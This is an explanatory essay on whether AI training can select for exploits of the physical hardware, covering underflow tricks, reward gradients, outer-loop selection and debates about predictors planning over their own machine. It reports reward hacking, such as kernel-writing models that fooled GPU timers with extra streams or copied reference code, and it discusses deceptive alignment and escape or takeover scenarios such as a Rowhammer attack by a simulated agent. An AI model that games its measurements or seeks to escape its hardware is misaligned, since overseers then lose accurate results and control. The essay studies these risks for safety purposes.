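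Computer arithmetic is not quite linear, though. In the 32-bit format, the smallest ordinary number above zero is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. With certain settings, which TensorFlow used for most of its operations, the machine replaces anything smaller with zero, which is called underflow. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of addition. If m is that smallest number, the exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. Adding the first two first gives 0.9m, which becomes 0, so the total is m. Adding the last two first gives −0.6m, which also becomes 0, so the total is 2.5m.

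Foerster built a three-layer linear network to recognise handwritten digits, and scaled its internal numbers down by a factor of 2¹²⁵ so that they were close to this limit. Backpropagation could not use the underflow, because it differentiates the formulas for multiplication and addition, which are linear. A linear network trained that way classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly. Foerster then used evolution strategies, a relative of numerical differentiation. The method adds random noise to all the weights at once, scores many noisy copies, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. The network then classified more than 99% of the training images and 96.7% of the test images correctly. Foerster attributes the improvement to the underflow.

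Foerster's experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of Byrnes's reply, and it supports him. A quirk of the machine's arithmetic could improve the score, and only the method that measured the score used it. The evidence is limited, though, because Foerster placed the numbers in the underflow range on purpose and tested one small network on an easy task. Underflow is also not a fault, since the number format and the software settings provide for it.

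An engineer checking a training set-up needs to ask whether the derivative of each operation takes the effect into account, as well as whether the hardware is faulty. If the "nominal loss" means whatever a correctly working machine computes, then f and F are equal in Foerster's network. Backpropagation still misses the effect, because the formulas that the software differentiates don't match the program as it runs.

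### Rewards are measured

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a measurement, like Thompson's voltage. Policy gradients backpropagate only through the network's action probabilities. The reward is a number that determines how strongly to reinforce the action.

Suppose a network chooses between two actions, A and B. It computes a raw score z for A, called a logit, and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). After each choice, the training program changes z in proportion to the reward multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. That slope is 1 − p if the network chose A, and −p if it chose B. Since it chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, the average push on z is

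p × (1 − p) × R_A − (1 − p) × p × R_B = p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B),

where R_A and R_B are the rewards that follow the two actions.

Suppose action A exploits a quirk of the machine, has probability p = 0.01, and earns a reward of 1.1, while B earns 1. The average push toward A is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099. This is small, but it is always in the same direction, and it grows as A becomes more common, reaching 0.025 at p = 0.5. With a step size of 1, the average push would raise A's probability from 1% to 50% in about 1,080 updates. The push doesn't depend on how A earned the extra 0.1, so a corrupted reward record has the same effect as honest work.

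If the exploit leaves the reward unchanged, R_A − R_B is zero and so is the average push. Individual updates can still be large. With a reward of 1 for both actions, choosing A once raises z by 0.99 and choosing B once lowers it by 0.01, so it takes 99 choices of B on average to cancel one choice of A. A useless action can become more common for a while by chance. Most programs reduce this noise by first subtracting the average reward, which removes the push entirely when the two rewards are equal.

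Policy gradients also can't reinforce an exploit until the network tries it. If p is one in a trillion, the network will probably never sample A during training, however large the reward. Backpropagation on a known answer doesn't have this limit, because it can raise the probability of the right word even if the network would never have produced it.

These calculations treat the exploit as an action. An effect of the network's own forward pass is different, because the reward may then depend on the weights directly as well as on the action. Write the average reward as J(θ) = Σ π(a) R(a, θ), where π(a) is the probability of action a under the weights θ. By the product rule, its slope is

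∇J = Σ R(a, θ) ∇π(a) + Σ π(a) ∇R(a, θ).

Policy gradients estimate only the first sum. They leave out the second, which covers any effect of the weights on the reward that doesn't go through the choice of action. Suppose certain weights make the forward pass corrupt the reward record and add 0.1 whichever action the network takes. A and B both gain 0.1, so the difference between them stays the same, and on average training doesn't push towards the corruption. Evolution strategies would push towards it, because they compare the total reward of different sets of weights.

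But a forward pass that leads to A involves different numbers from one that leads to B. If the corruption occurs only when the network is about to choose A, then only A's reward goes up, and training makes both A and the corruption more common. So policy gradients can select for a hardware side effect when it affects the reward and happens more often with some actions than with others. An engineer can't rule this out just because the program uses backpropagation, and has to check the whole path by which the reward is measured.

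Some reinforcement learning methods also train a value estimate, the network's guess at how much reward will follow from its current situation. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* notes in passing that this guess is about something that hasn't happened yet, so there might be a problematic incentive if computing it could influence what happens through some exotic side channel. A high estimate that helped cause a high reward would look accurate, so training wouldn't correct it.

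### Programs that fool the stopwatch

The reward already depends on the physical machine when models are trained to write fast GPU code. The model writes a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, and the training software runs it, checks the result and times it. Faster kernels get more reward.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks, and found that it had learned to exploit a flaw in the timing. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at once. The model's programs created extra streams, where work could run untimed. Of the 250 programs, 82 exploited this flaw. The reported speedup was 18-fold, but the computation was no faster than before. After Li and colleagues changed the reward and the training procedure to prevent such tricks, the average speedup was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold.

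A program with an extra stream got a shorter recorded time and therefore a larger reward, which made similar programs more likely whether or not the model understood the timer. Li and colleagues also put earlier programs and their scores into the model's prompts, so the false times could influence later programs even before any weights changed. They warn that detecting such tricks often takes careful human inspection.

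Common ways of processing the reward can make this worse. *Kevin* (2025), another paper on training models to write kernels, reports that smaller models often copied the reference program instead of writing their own. When a model can't solve a task honestly, the cheating programs may be the only ones that earn any reward, and normalisation then makes training reinforce them disproportionately. The training program takes several attempts at the same task, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one attempt out of 16 earns a small reward r and the rest earn nothing. After normalisation its score is √15, or about 3.9, and each of the others scores about −0.26. The r cancels out, so a reward of 0.001 counts nearly as much as a reward of 1 and, as with Adam, an engineer can't dismiss an effect because it is small.

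Better measurement removes some of these routes. In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), the reward uses the median time of five runs, penalises programs whose times vary a lot, and caps speedups at 16-fold. This prevents one lucky timing from dominating the reward. These measures do much less against a trick that works every time, because the median is then false too and there is no variance to penalise. The cap would hardly help against a false 18-fold speedup, which would still be rewarded as a 16-fold one.

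*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by controlling the machine. Its test software locks the GPU's clock speed, clears one of its caches, runs each program in a separate process, and scans the code for known tricks. Even so, when the researchers ran an AI agent on their 235 tasks, they flagged 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to game the evaluation. They tested the agent without training it, so the figure measures how often a capable system produces such programs, not how strongly training would reinforce them.

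All these tricks are in the text that the model writes, so they are effects of its outputs. Whether a model that has learned them would go on to exploit hardware without any reward depends on how it generalises, which we can't work out from the arithmetic of policy gradients. But the same timing set-up could also let a physical effect of the model's own forward pass change the reward. If one GPU both runs the model and times its programs, a forward pass that heats the chip may slow the clock and lengthen the times. If it slows every program equally, none of them gains an advantage. But if long answers heat the chip more and their programs are timed while it is still hot, short answers get more reward, and training will favour them partly because of the heat. Locking the clock at a speed that the GPU can sustain, or timing the programs on another machine, would prevent this.

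## Other routes by which a side effect can persist or spread

A side effect that changes neither the loss nor the reward can still grow during training, because the weights that cause it may also help lower the loss or raise the reward.

### By-products of useful weights

In the earlier example with weights a and b, only the idle weight b caused a side effect. Suppose instead that a causes it. The network outputs a, the right answer is 1, and running the network disturbs memory in proportion to a². As training moves a from 0 to 1, the loss falls and the disturbance rises from 0 to 1. But if the right answer were 0 and a started at 1, the same update rule would reduce the disturbance to 0. In Sober's terms, the first case is selection for the right output and selection of the disturbance.

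By-products like this recur whenever someone trains the same network on the same task and the same kind of chip, because the task determines a and the physics of the chip determines what a does to memory. LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning large models, probably has a by-product of this kind. It adds pairs of small matrices to the network and fills one matrix in each pair with zeros at the start. GPUs use less power when they multiply zeros, so these multiplications should use more power as training replaces the zeros. This should happen in almost every LoRA run, though the matrices are too small for it to increase total power use much.

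Training can produce a side effect regularly even if the effect isn't useful. Suppose the output is a₁ + a₂, the right answer is 1, and the disturbance is a₁² + a₂². The loss is zero whenever the weights sum to 1, but the disturbance is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and 13 at (3, −2). The loss always has the same slope for both weights, so training moves them by the same amount and preserves their starting difference. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while one that starts at (0.3, −0.3) ends at (0.8, 0.2), with a disturbance of 0.68. If corrupting a photograph took a disturbance of 13, only a run that happened to start with the right difference would do it.

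A side effect can be intricate if the skill behind it is intricate. A router that learns to send French text to particular experts also creates a pattern of memory use that reveals when the input is French. An eavesdropper can exploit this pattern, but the eavesdropper does the tuning, by learning to decode whatever the network leaks.

Other by-products come from the training program and hardly depend on the weights. In a large run, thousands of GPUs compute in step, then pause to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power drawn by an NVIDIA H100 falls by about 80% within milliseconds at such a pause. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reports that the swings across a whole data centre can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Nearly any weights would produce these swings, so they give no reason to prefer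 one network to another.

### Drift

Weights also wander at random if their slopes vary from batch to batch but average to zero. In a simple random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 times as many steps take a weight only about 10 times as far. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites experiments in which a network's weights spread out in roughly this way.

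Researchers disagree about how far weights drift in directions that hardly affect the loss. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reviews several theories that predict about the same amount of random movement in most directions. But *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) implies less movement in directions where the loss is flatter. An exploit unrelated to the loss would lie in the flat directions, so if the second view is right, the weights drift least in the directions that matter for the exploit.

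A policy can also drift under policy-gradient training, as in the earlier case of two actions, A and B, that both earn a reward of 1. Suppose the network starts by choosing each half the time. With a step size of 0.01 and no subtraction of the average reward, each update moves the logit for A up or down by about 0.005. After 10,000 updates the logit will typically be about 0.5 from where it started, so the network will choose A about 62% or 38% of the time. If A earned 1.1 instead of 1, the extra reward would raise its probability to about 87% in the same number of updates. The gap between this effect and drift would widen over a longer run, because the steady push from the extra reward adds up while random steps mostly cancel. But once drift has made one of the actions rare, the updates become smaller on average, so that action may stay rare for a long time.

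Biologists treat drift as an alternative to selection, and the same distinction applies here. A is in the final network by luck, since training didn't select for it and it wasn't linked to anything useful.

Random drift is a poor way to build a complicated exploit. Suppose an exploit needs 40 bits to be right, and drift flips one of them at random at each step. When 20 are right, the next flip is equally likely to help or hurt. When 30 are right, it breaks a right bit three times out of four. When 39 are right, it completes the exploit only one time in 40, and the flip after that breaks it again. Real weights don't move in single-bit flips, but there are still many more ways to spoil a nearly complete exploit than to finish it.

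Faulty hardware can also add random changes to the weights. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without any error signal. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of such errors. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, using software that produces identical results on healthy servers. During pre-training (the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text), the loss was almost identical on faulty and healthy servers, but the weights gradually diverged. When the researchers reset the weights after every update to isolate the errors from a single step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's size.

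The results suggest that the faults weren't steering the weights. Some servers made errors far more often than others, yet on most of them the weights diverged at similar rates. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error puts training on a different path, and that the shape of the loss then largely determines how fast the paths separate. They didn't measure whether the new weights caused more errors, which would be the direct test. When they fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and the answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. On one server, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on one task, and the resulting model got every test question wrong.

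A normal loss is weak evidence that hardware faults haven't changed the weights. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits inside a GPU's matrix multiplications, much more often than real faults would. In their main comparison, the weights changed in every run, but the loss on held-out text usually stayed close to normal. The size of the initial jump in the loss can also be a poor guide to a fault's lasting effect. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two small language models. Faults in the numbers that decide which earlier words the model attends to barely moved the loss at first, but left it furthest from normal at the end. Other faults in the forward pass caused larger jumps that faded as training continued.

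These two experiments used temporary faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) points out that permanent defects also occur in production and that researchers know much less about their cumulative effect. A permanent defect might matter more, since the rest of the network could adapt to a constant error. That adaptation would be ordinary learning, though, because the error would be changing the outputs and the loss.

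### When engineers decide which weights survive

Outside the weight update, engineers make choices such as which runs to stop or restart and which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to build on or release. These choices form an outer loop. Because engineers care about crashes, speed and cost as well as accuracy, this loop can select for a physical effect that is not reflected in any loss.

Crashes are common in large runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models, covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and six of those to silent data corruption. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Google's engineers reported that such corruption occurred every week or two while they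 were training Gemini.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware again caused 78% of them. Silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 of the interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs.

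A network's own heat can contribute to a crash. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that training models with 7 billion weights tended to overheat GPUs, which could cause errors in memory and in the links between chips. The server room became about 5°C warmer. If one set of weights ran hotter than another and crashed more often, discarding crashed runs would select for the cooler set because of a hardware side effect, even if both sets had the same loss.

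Crashes probably select very weakly among weights. After a crash, engineers usually resume from the last checkpoint, which is a slightly earlier version of the same network and runs about as hot, so selection has very little variation to act on. Engineers also tend to attribute failures to the hardware. Salpekar and colleagues traced their 37 numerical failures to seven servers, so the outer loop in this case removes bad servers and doesn't change the weights' design. In one of the failures, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and the engineers worked out which server held them.

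Salpekar and colleagues also describe a method that lets a fault influence training more directly. They divide the GPUs into groups that each train on different data, and when a GPU fails, only its group stops. This raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%, but it also means that a physical failure determines which examples contribute to an update. If certain examples made chips fail more often, the network would learn less from them. In tests on 256 GPUs, the researchers found no significant effect on the final model's quality. But those tests measured how losing groups in general affects quality and did not examine whether particular examples cause failures.

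Choosing checkpoints by speed could select for weights more strongly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* cites a measurement by Bhalachandra and colleagues in which an A100 multiplied matrices at 19.4 trillion operations per second when their values were fixed and 18.6 trillion when they were random. If a company had two checkpoints with equal test scores and released the one that ran slightly faster, it could be selecting for weights that use less power. The difference between two working networks is probably well below that 4%, so other causes of variation could easily hide it. The throughput of the Llama 3 run varied by 1–2% over the day because hotter air around noon affected the GPUs' clock speeds. An engineer who timed one checkpoint at noon and the other at midnight might just pick the one timed in cooler air.

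Engineers usually compare whole designs on speed and cost, since changing the number of layers or the number format affects both much more than changing the weights. They also address power swings through design choices. *EasyRider* says that some new data-centre projects failed to win approval because training can destabilise the grid, and it proposes a new power supply for the racks, which solves the problem without changing the network.

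Discarding runs can also unintentionally select for quiet faults. Suppose engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint whenever the loss jumps. Based on Xia and colleagues' results, this would remove many faults that would have faded anyway and keep some that do lasting damage. The faults that remained in the final weights would disproportionately be ones that didn't make the loss jump.

### An experiment with population-based training

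In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what an outer loop can add to ordinary training when a system can change the data it later receives. A news recommender, for example, could improve its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The researchers call the incentive to do this "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there.

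In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be 0 at the next step. Predicting 0.6 therefore adds 0.36 to the average squared error now but removes all uncertainty about the first number at the next step. Ordinary gradient training ignores this later benefit, because the gradient for the second prediction depends only on that prediction's own error, which pushes it back towards 0.

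Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate (the step size of the updates). The loss function stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often took the bargain.

Drift helps to explain how this could start. If each update uses a single sample, the prediction for the second number fluctuates around 0. It exceeds 0.5 about once in three million steps with a learning rate of 0.01, but about 7% of the time with a learning rate of 0.1. The outer loop can copy learners whose predictions have exceeded 0.5, and it can also favour learning rates that make this happen more often. Random changes that gradient training would have reversed can then spread through the population.

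Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current move, but lowers the next reward by 1. The researchers set up the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it was supposed to defect. Learners trained with policy gradients alone did defect, but those trained with population-based training often cooperated when the population was large enough and the intervals were short. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

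Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop evaluated only one move at a time. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so cooperators tend to have higher current rewards, and the outer loop picks up this correlation. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can make the same mistake without an outer loop. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although the researchers had to choose special starting conditions to get this result.

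They also simulated a news recommender with 20 learners and scored them on how accurately they predicted clicks. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

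One remedy was to keep moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to another. This mostly worked in the two simple tests, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in the recommender. For a hardware effect, the equivalent would be to move runs between machines, so that a network didn't benefit from leaving a machine in a favourable state.

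These experiments are good evidence that an outer loop can select for an effect that does not enter the gradient, but much weaker evidence about hardware. The learners acted through their outputs, in simulated worlds built to reward the effect, and in the number-prediction test the exploit only required moving one number past 0.5. The effect also changed a later loss or reward, which the outer loop measured. The closest hardware equivalent would be a forward pass that corrupted the next batch of data and made it easier to predict. Damage to another user's photographs changes no score, so population-based training would not select for it either.

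### How much selection an outer loop supplies

The number of runs an outer loop chooses among limits how strongly it can select. Suppose each run has probability p of developing a certain exploit. The chance that at least one of 16 runs has it is at most 16p, so choosing among them can make the exploit at most 16 times as likely (4 bits of selection). If p is 2⁻⁴⁰, this raises the probability to at most about one in 70 billion. But if a crude effect appears in one run in 32, the same choice can raise its probability from 3% to about 40%. Outer loops are therefore a serious concern for crude effects but a minor one for elaborate exploits, unless the selection is repeated many times.

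Those figures assume that the engineers' choice depends only on the exploit. If they pick the run with the lowest loss, and the exploit is unrelated to the loss, the choice provides no bits of selection for the exploit. Choosing among 1,000 checkpoints provides at most 10 bits, and usually far fewer if they come from a single run, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network.

Repeated selection can supply many more bits. Each round of population-based training can at most double the share of learners with a given trait, so it supplies at most 1 bit. A trait that always earned the best score could spread from one learner to all 1,000 in a population in 12 rounds. If each round rewarded a new partial improvement, 100 rounds could supply up to 100 bits, more than enough for the 40-bit exploit. Thompson's circuit search worked this way over thousands of generations.

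A selected network can also pass its traits to its successors by generating their training data. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds after pre-training. For each prompt, it usually sampled between 10 and 30 answers from the best checkpoint of the previous round and used another model to choose the best answer for further training. Choosing one answer out of 30 provides up to 4.9 bits of information, and Meta repeated this for a great many prompts. This selection acts on text, so it can favour a hardware effect only if the effect correlates with some feature of the text, such as its length.

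Weights can carry a hardware effect to a successor even if the text shows no sign of it. But Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings, which would break many delicate exploits. An exploit that needs a certain weight to be 2 would fail if that weight were 2 in one model and 0.1 in three others, because the average is 0.575. A by-product that all four models share, such as their power consumption, would probably remain after averaging.

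## Whether a predictor would learn to plan over its own hardware

Gradient training can't build a hardware exploit in small steps if the steps don't lower the loss. A person who wants to flip a bit doesn't need feedback on each step, because they can read about how memory works and figure out which accesses would flip it. A network might do the same if it contained a planner, meaning a learned process that compares possible actions by their predicted consequences. Training would then have selected for the planner because planning helps with the task, and the exploit would be one of the plans it produced.

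Reinforcement learning often rewards planning. The dispute is mainly about systems that learn only by prediction, such as a language model trained to predict the next word in existing documents, because their task doesn't seem to involve acting on the world.

### Why a predictor might contain a planner

The argument goes back to the essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to people who wanted to build a superintelligent "Oracle" that only answers questions, and who thought it would therefore need no goals. He replied that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what information to gather, which strategies to use, and which of many possible answers to give. He thinks people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who tells a friend the time doesn't notice wanting anything, but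 they had to look at a watch, which they had bought for that purpose.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also imagines giving the Oracle the goal of affecting the world only through its answers, and objects that no physical machine could achieve this. Electrons move through its transistors, and the gravity of a spinning hard drive slightly shifts objects in the next room. A reader recalls in the comments that programmers could once make large disk drives creep across the floor.

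Cohen and Hutter cite the essay as the source of what they call the Attention Director Argument, which they reconstruct in five steps. Imitating people means predicting what they would do. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about. Those decisions must serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are best served by first gaining complete control over humanity and then devoting all available resources to the goal. The process that makes the decisions will recognise this and do it.

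The last two steps go beyond the essay. Yudkowsky says that a powerful optimisation process without human values is very scary even if it only "wants to answer questions", but he doesn't describe a predictor seizing other computers. A rebuttal of the five steps could therefore succeed without refuting his main point that good prediction requires goal-directed choices.

Even that point doesn't guarantee a planner. Language models have a step called attention, which sets how much each earlier word contributes to the next guess. The weights determine this directly, without comparing the results of different choices. Training made those contributions useful by adjusting the weights to lower the loss, so the steering that Yudkowsky describes can take place during training rather than inside the trained network.

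A better reason to expect a planner is that a language model has to predict people, and people plan. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should approximate the process behind them, which includes planning. For instance, a model that continues a thriller may have to work out how the villain would get into the vault.

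Cohen and Hutter respond to a similar argument by saying that planning needs inputs: a goal, a list of available actions, and a description of what those actions do. Suppose a network predicts the emails of someone who is trying to get computers manufactured. The actions are keystrokes, and their effects are whatever the emails would achieve. The planning produces the text of emails, but nothing sends them. The planning could directly affect the host machine only if its list of actions consisted of writing values into that machine's memory, and imitating the person never requires such a list.

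A predictor of human text therefore probably needs some ability to plan, but it is much less clear whether it would ever apply this ability to its own hardware.

### Processing for the sake of outside effects

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes extends his distinction between within-universe and 4th-wall-breaking consequences to the reasons for each processing step. He calls processing "4th-wall-breaking" if any operation is more likely to happen specifically because of its anticipated effects on the outside world, and "within-universe" otherwise.

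The anticipation doesn't have to be an explicit forecast. A robot that repeats a movement because it once earned a reward is breaking the fourth wall. A network that hammers memory by accident isn't, unless it then does so more often than chance would predict. When a commenter said that every processing step affects the outside world, Byrnes agreed and compared such effects to a butterfly's wingbeat leading to a tornado, where the tornado may be real but doesn't help explain why the butterfly flapped.

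Byrnes expects training to reward some kinds of search inside a predictor. A network might consider several ways of processing a passage and use the one it estimates is most promising. AI safety researchers call a learned search of this kind a mesa-optimizer. If the network estimates badly, it makes bad predictions until the gradient corrects it. But he sees no reason the search would consider effects outside the computation. Doing this a little doesn't lower the loss, and the subject matter doesn't seem to require it. He also doubts that it would arise by chance, though he describes the argument as a hunch.

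Some kinds of self-knowledge would not be enough either. Byrnes imagines recording a predictor's internal activity on one step and giving it the recording to predict on the next. The network might learn to predict its own habits fairly well and still treat them as one more thing to predict. It would be planning over its own hardware only if it chose a computation now to make the next recording easier to predict.

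Byrnes offers two counterexamples to his own view. One involves the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a computation on somebody else's machine. Some people take it seriously enough that they may occasionally try to influence whoever is running the simulation. If the hypothesis were true, the operators would have seen a long stretch of purely within-universe processing and then a few attempts to reach them, which they had done nothing to encourage. Byrnes thinks this was a short step for humans, who already choose actions for their effects on a world they are unsure about, but that it might be a longer step for a predictor.

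A planner whose only goal is to predict the next word also has less to gain than a believer, who may think that the simulators could grant eternal life, so that even a tiny chance seems worth an effort. The loss on a word is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.105, and no exploit can reduce it below 0. If the planner saw a one-in-a-million chance that disturbing memory would help, it could expect a gain of at most about 10⁻⁷, so the attempt wouldn't be worth even a very slight loss of accuracy.

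The other counterexample is an agent inside the predictor's model of the world. Byrnes says he might look for signs that he was in a simulation and, if he found any, try to hack his way out. A predictor that modelled him closely might simulate him devising a Rowhammer attack, and running the simulation might carry out the attack. He thinks the logic is "pretty sound".

To exploit the hardware, the simulated person would have to know how the network encodes his thoughts and which thoughts would make the real machine access the right rows of memory. Such thoughts may not exist in a dense network, because the order of memory accesses hardly depends on the numbers being processed. Predicting what someone would write also doesn't require a complete emulation of their mind, so a network could produce a convincing blog post about an escape attempt without simulating anything that could escape.

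Byrnes suggests that an AI system containing the predictor could learn not to emulate hostile algorithms step by step, or to do so only in a secure sandbox. A commenter objected that such algorithms might appear early in training, before the system was able to protect itself. Byrnes agreed that this was a risk, and said he disliked safety plans that depend on the system learning to protect itself in time.

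### Simplicity without incentive

In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote a 2019 paper on planners inside trained networks, objected that Byrnes was relying too much on incentives. Hubinger worries about deceptive alignment, in which a network has a goal of its own and performs well in training only as a means to it. He expects this mainly because such a network may be the simplest one that performs well, and training may find it for that reason rather than because training selects for deception.

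Byrnes finds this very plausible for some systems, such as a robot that manufactures widgets. The robot has to substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so any successful version must be able to plan in the real world. The simplest way to finish the design might be to give it a trivial goal, such as making all its camera pixels white, and let it work out that making good widgets is currently the best way to achieve that goal. But a predictor doesn't need real-world planning. A network without it would predict equally well and, he thinks, be simpler.

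He then anticipated the reply that a network that can already model the world and search over strategies might be able to do real-world planning without an additional part. Hubinger said this was basically his objection. Neither gave evidence about which kind of network is simpler.

Krueger's point makes Byrnes's comparison seem unfair, because a good predictor of human text may have to plan as the people it predicts would. A fairer comparison would be between two networks that both do this, only one of which also connects its planning to the machine it runs on. That connection doesn't lower the loss, so the network without it should be simpler, unless a good understanding of the world provides the connection with no added complexity.

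### Model N and Model M

Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor would not automatically learn to plan over its own hardware. They published their paper in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, and a manuscript had been circulating since at least April 2024. In the manuscript, they grant that a predictor might contain a planner, which they call a subagent, and that this planner might know a great deal about Earth. Their argument is about how the planner represents the consequences of its own actions.

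A predictor that plans chooses what its network computes next, with the goal of making an accurate prediction. To choose, it needs a model that estimates how accurate the prediction would be after each possible action. Model N covers only the effects inside the computation, up to the moment the prediction comes out. Model M represents the same actions as events in a particular computer on Earth, which can affect the rest of the planet through side channels as well as through the output.

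Suppose the network is predicting the word after "The capital of Australia is", and the planner can have it either recall facts about geography or search the document for a repeated phrase. Model N might estimate that the first option gives the right word a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.10. Model M would produce the same estimates and also predict how each option changes the chip's power draw and where the heat goes. If these physical changes don't affect the network before it makes its prediction, the planner would choose geography with either model, but Model M requires more computation.

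Occam's razor then favours Model N. One standard way to apply the razor is to halve a model's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If Model M takes 20 more bits, it starts out about a million times less likely than Model N, and the ratio stays the same as long as both models fit experience equally well. But each event that Model M predicted confidently and Model N gave a one-in-a-thousand chance would multiply the odds of Model M relative to Model N by about a thousand. Two such events would make the models about equally likely, and a third would make Model M much more likely.

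The argument therefore depends on whether the planner has ever seen its actions affect anything outside the computation. Cohen and Hutter say it almost certainly hasn't. Until a side channel first produces a visible effect, the planner has no evidence for Model M, so it uses Model N and has no reason to look for side channels. The first visible effect would have to be an accident, which they consider very unlikely on well-built hardware.

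One objection is that Model M isn't more complex, because the planner already needs a detailed model of Earth to predict what people write, and Earth contains the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter give two answers.

A model of Earth describes what actually happens, whereas a planner must also consider actions it won't take. To evaluate such an action, the planner would have to find the right computer in its model of Earth, change that computer's state to match the action, and work out what follows. The model of Earth doesn't include instructions for doing this.

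Their other, more general answer is that a world has no inputs or outputs, but a model used for choosing actions must have both, and the laws of physics don't determine where they go. Similarly, the streets and buildings on a map don't determine where the "you are here" marker goes, however detailed the map is, so somebody has to add it.

This argument seems right. Knowing that chips suffer from Rowhammer is different from knowing which of one's own choices would cause it, and only the second helps a planner decide. However, this shows only that Model M has some extra complexity. The manuscript calls Model N much simpler, but doesn't estimate the complexity of either model.

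### Whether a first effect could already have happened

Many hardware effects are fairly common. Heat can change the last digits of a GPU's results, so on some machines the network's activity already contains traces of the surroundings. Random hardware errors are also common in large training runs.

These effects are poor evidence for Model M because they hardly depend on the planner's choices. A random error is just as likely after the planner chooses geography as after it searches the document. The planner could learn that its choices matter only if some of them were regularly followed by a disturbance and others weren't.

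A network that learns only from recorded text would also have difficulty learning that its choice of computation can disturb memory cells. Only its weights carry over from one training example to the next, so it can learn from a hardware fault only through the weight update. Backpropagation calculates that update from the program's formulas, which include no link between a choice of computation and a disturbed memory cell. A bit flip that ruined a prediction would change the weights, but there is no reason to expect the change to reflect which choice caused the error. This supports Cohen and Hutter's premise better than the reliability of hardware does, because it holds even on a machine with frequent faults.

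Engineers can strengthen the premise further. *Side-channels* argues that although it is hard to stop information leaking out of a computation, it is possible to stop an attacker inside from learning about the outside. The sandbox must have error-correcting memory and no clock, network connection, randomness or other source of unpredictable behaviour. The inputs must also reveal nothing about the outside, so they should be equally likely in, for example, a universe where octopus minds had built the AI. The essay says that these conditions don't hold by default. Training on human text clearly violates the condition on inputs, GPU training often behaves unpredictably, and error correction on GPUs doesn't stop every attack.

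### When the training text describes the hardware

A language model can also learn about hardware from its training text, which includes GPU manuals, papers about Rowhammer, and articles about language models. A commenter on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* pointed out that predicting a report on a security flaw, or an essay about AI risk, already requires some understanding of how computations affect the outside world.

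Byrnes agreed but thought a network could have all this knowledge while "trying to [understand] the universe from outside it". It might predict that a security researcher would find a certain flaw, or even that a language model on a certain chip would disturb memory, without treating its own processing as part of the same physical world. The commenter found the phrase confusing but connected it with the problem of turning third-person knowledge into first-person knowledge. The commenter suggested that developers might be able to control that step if it isn't automatic.

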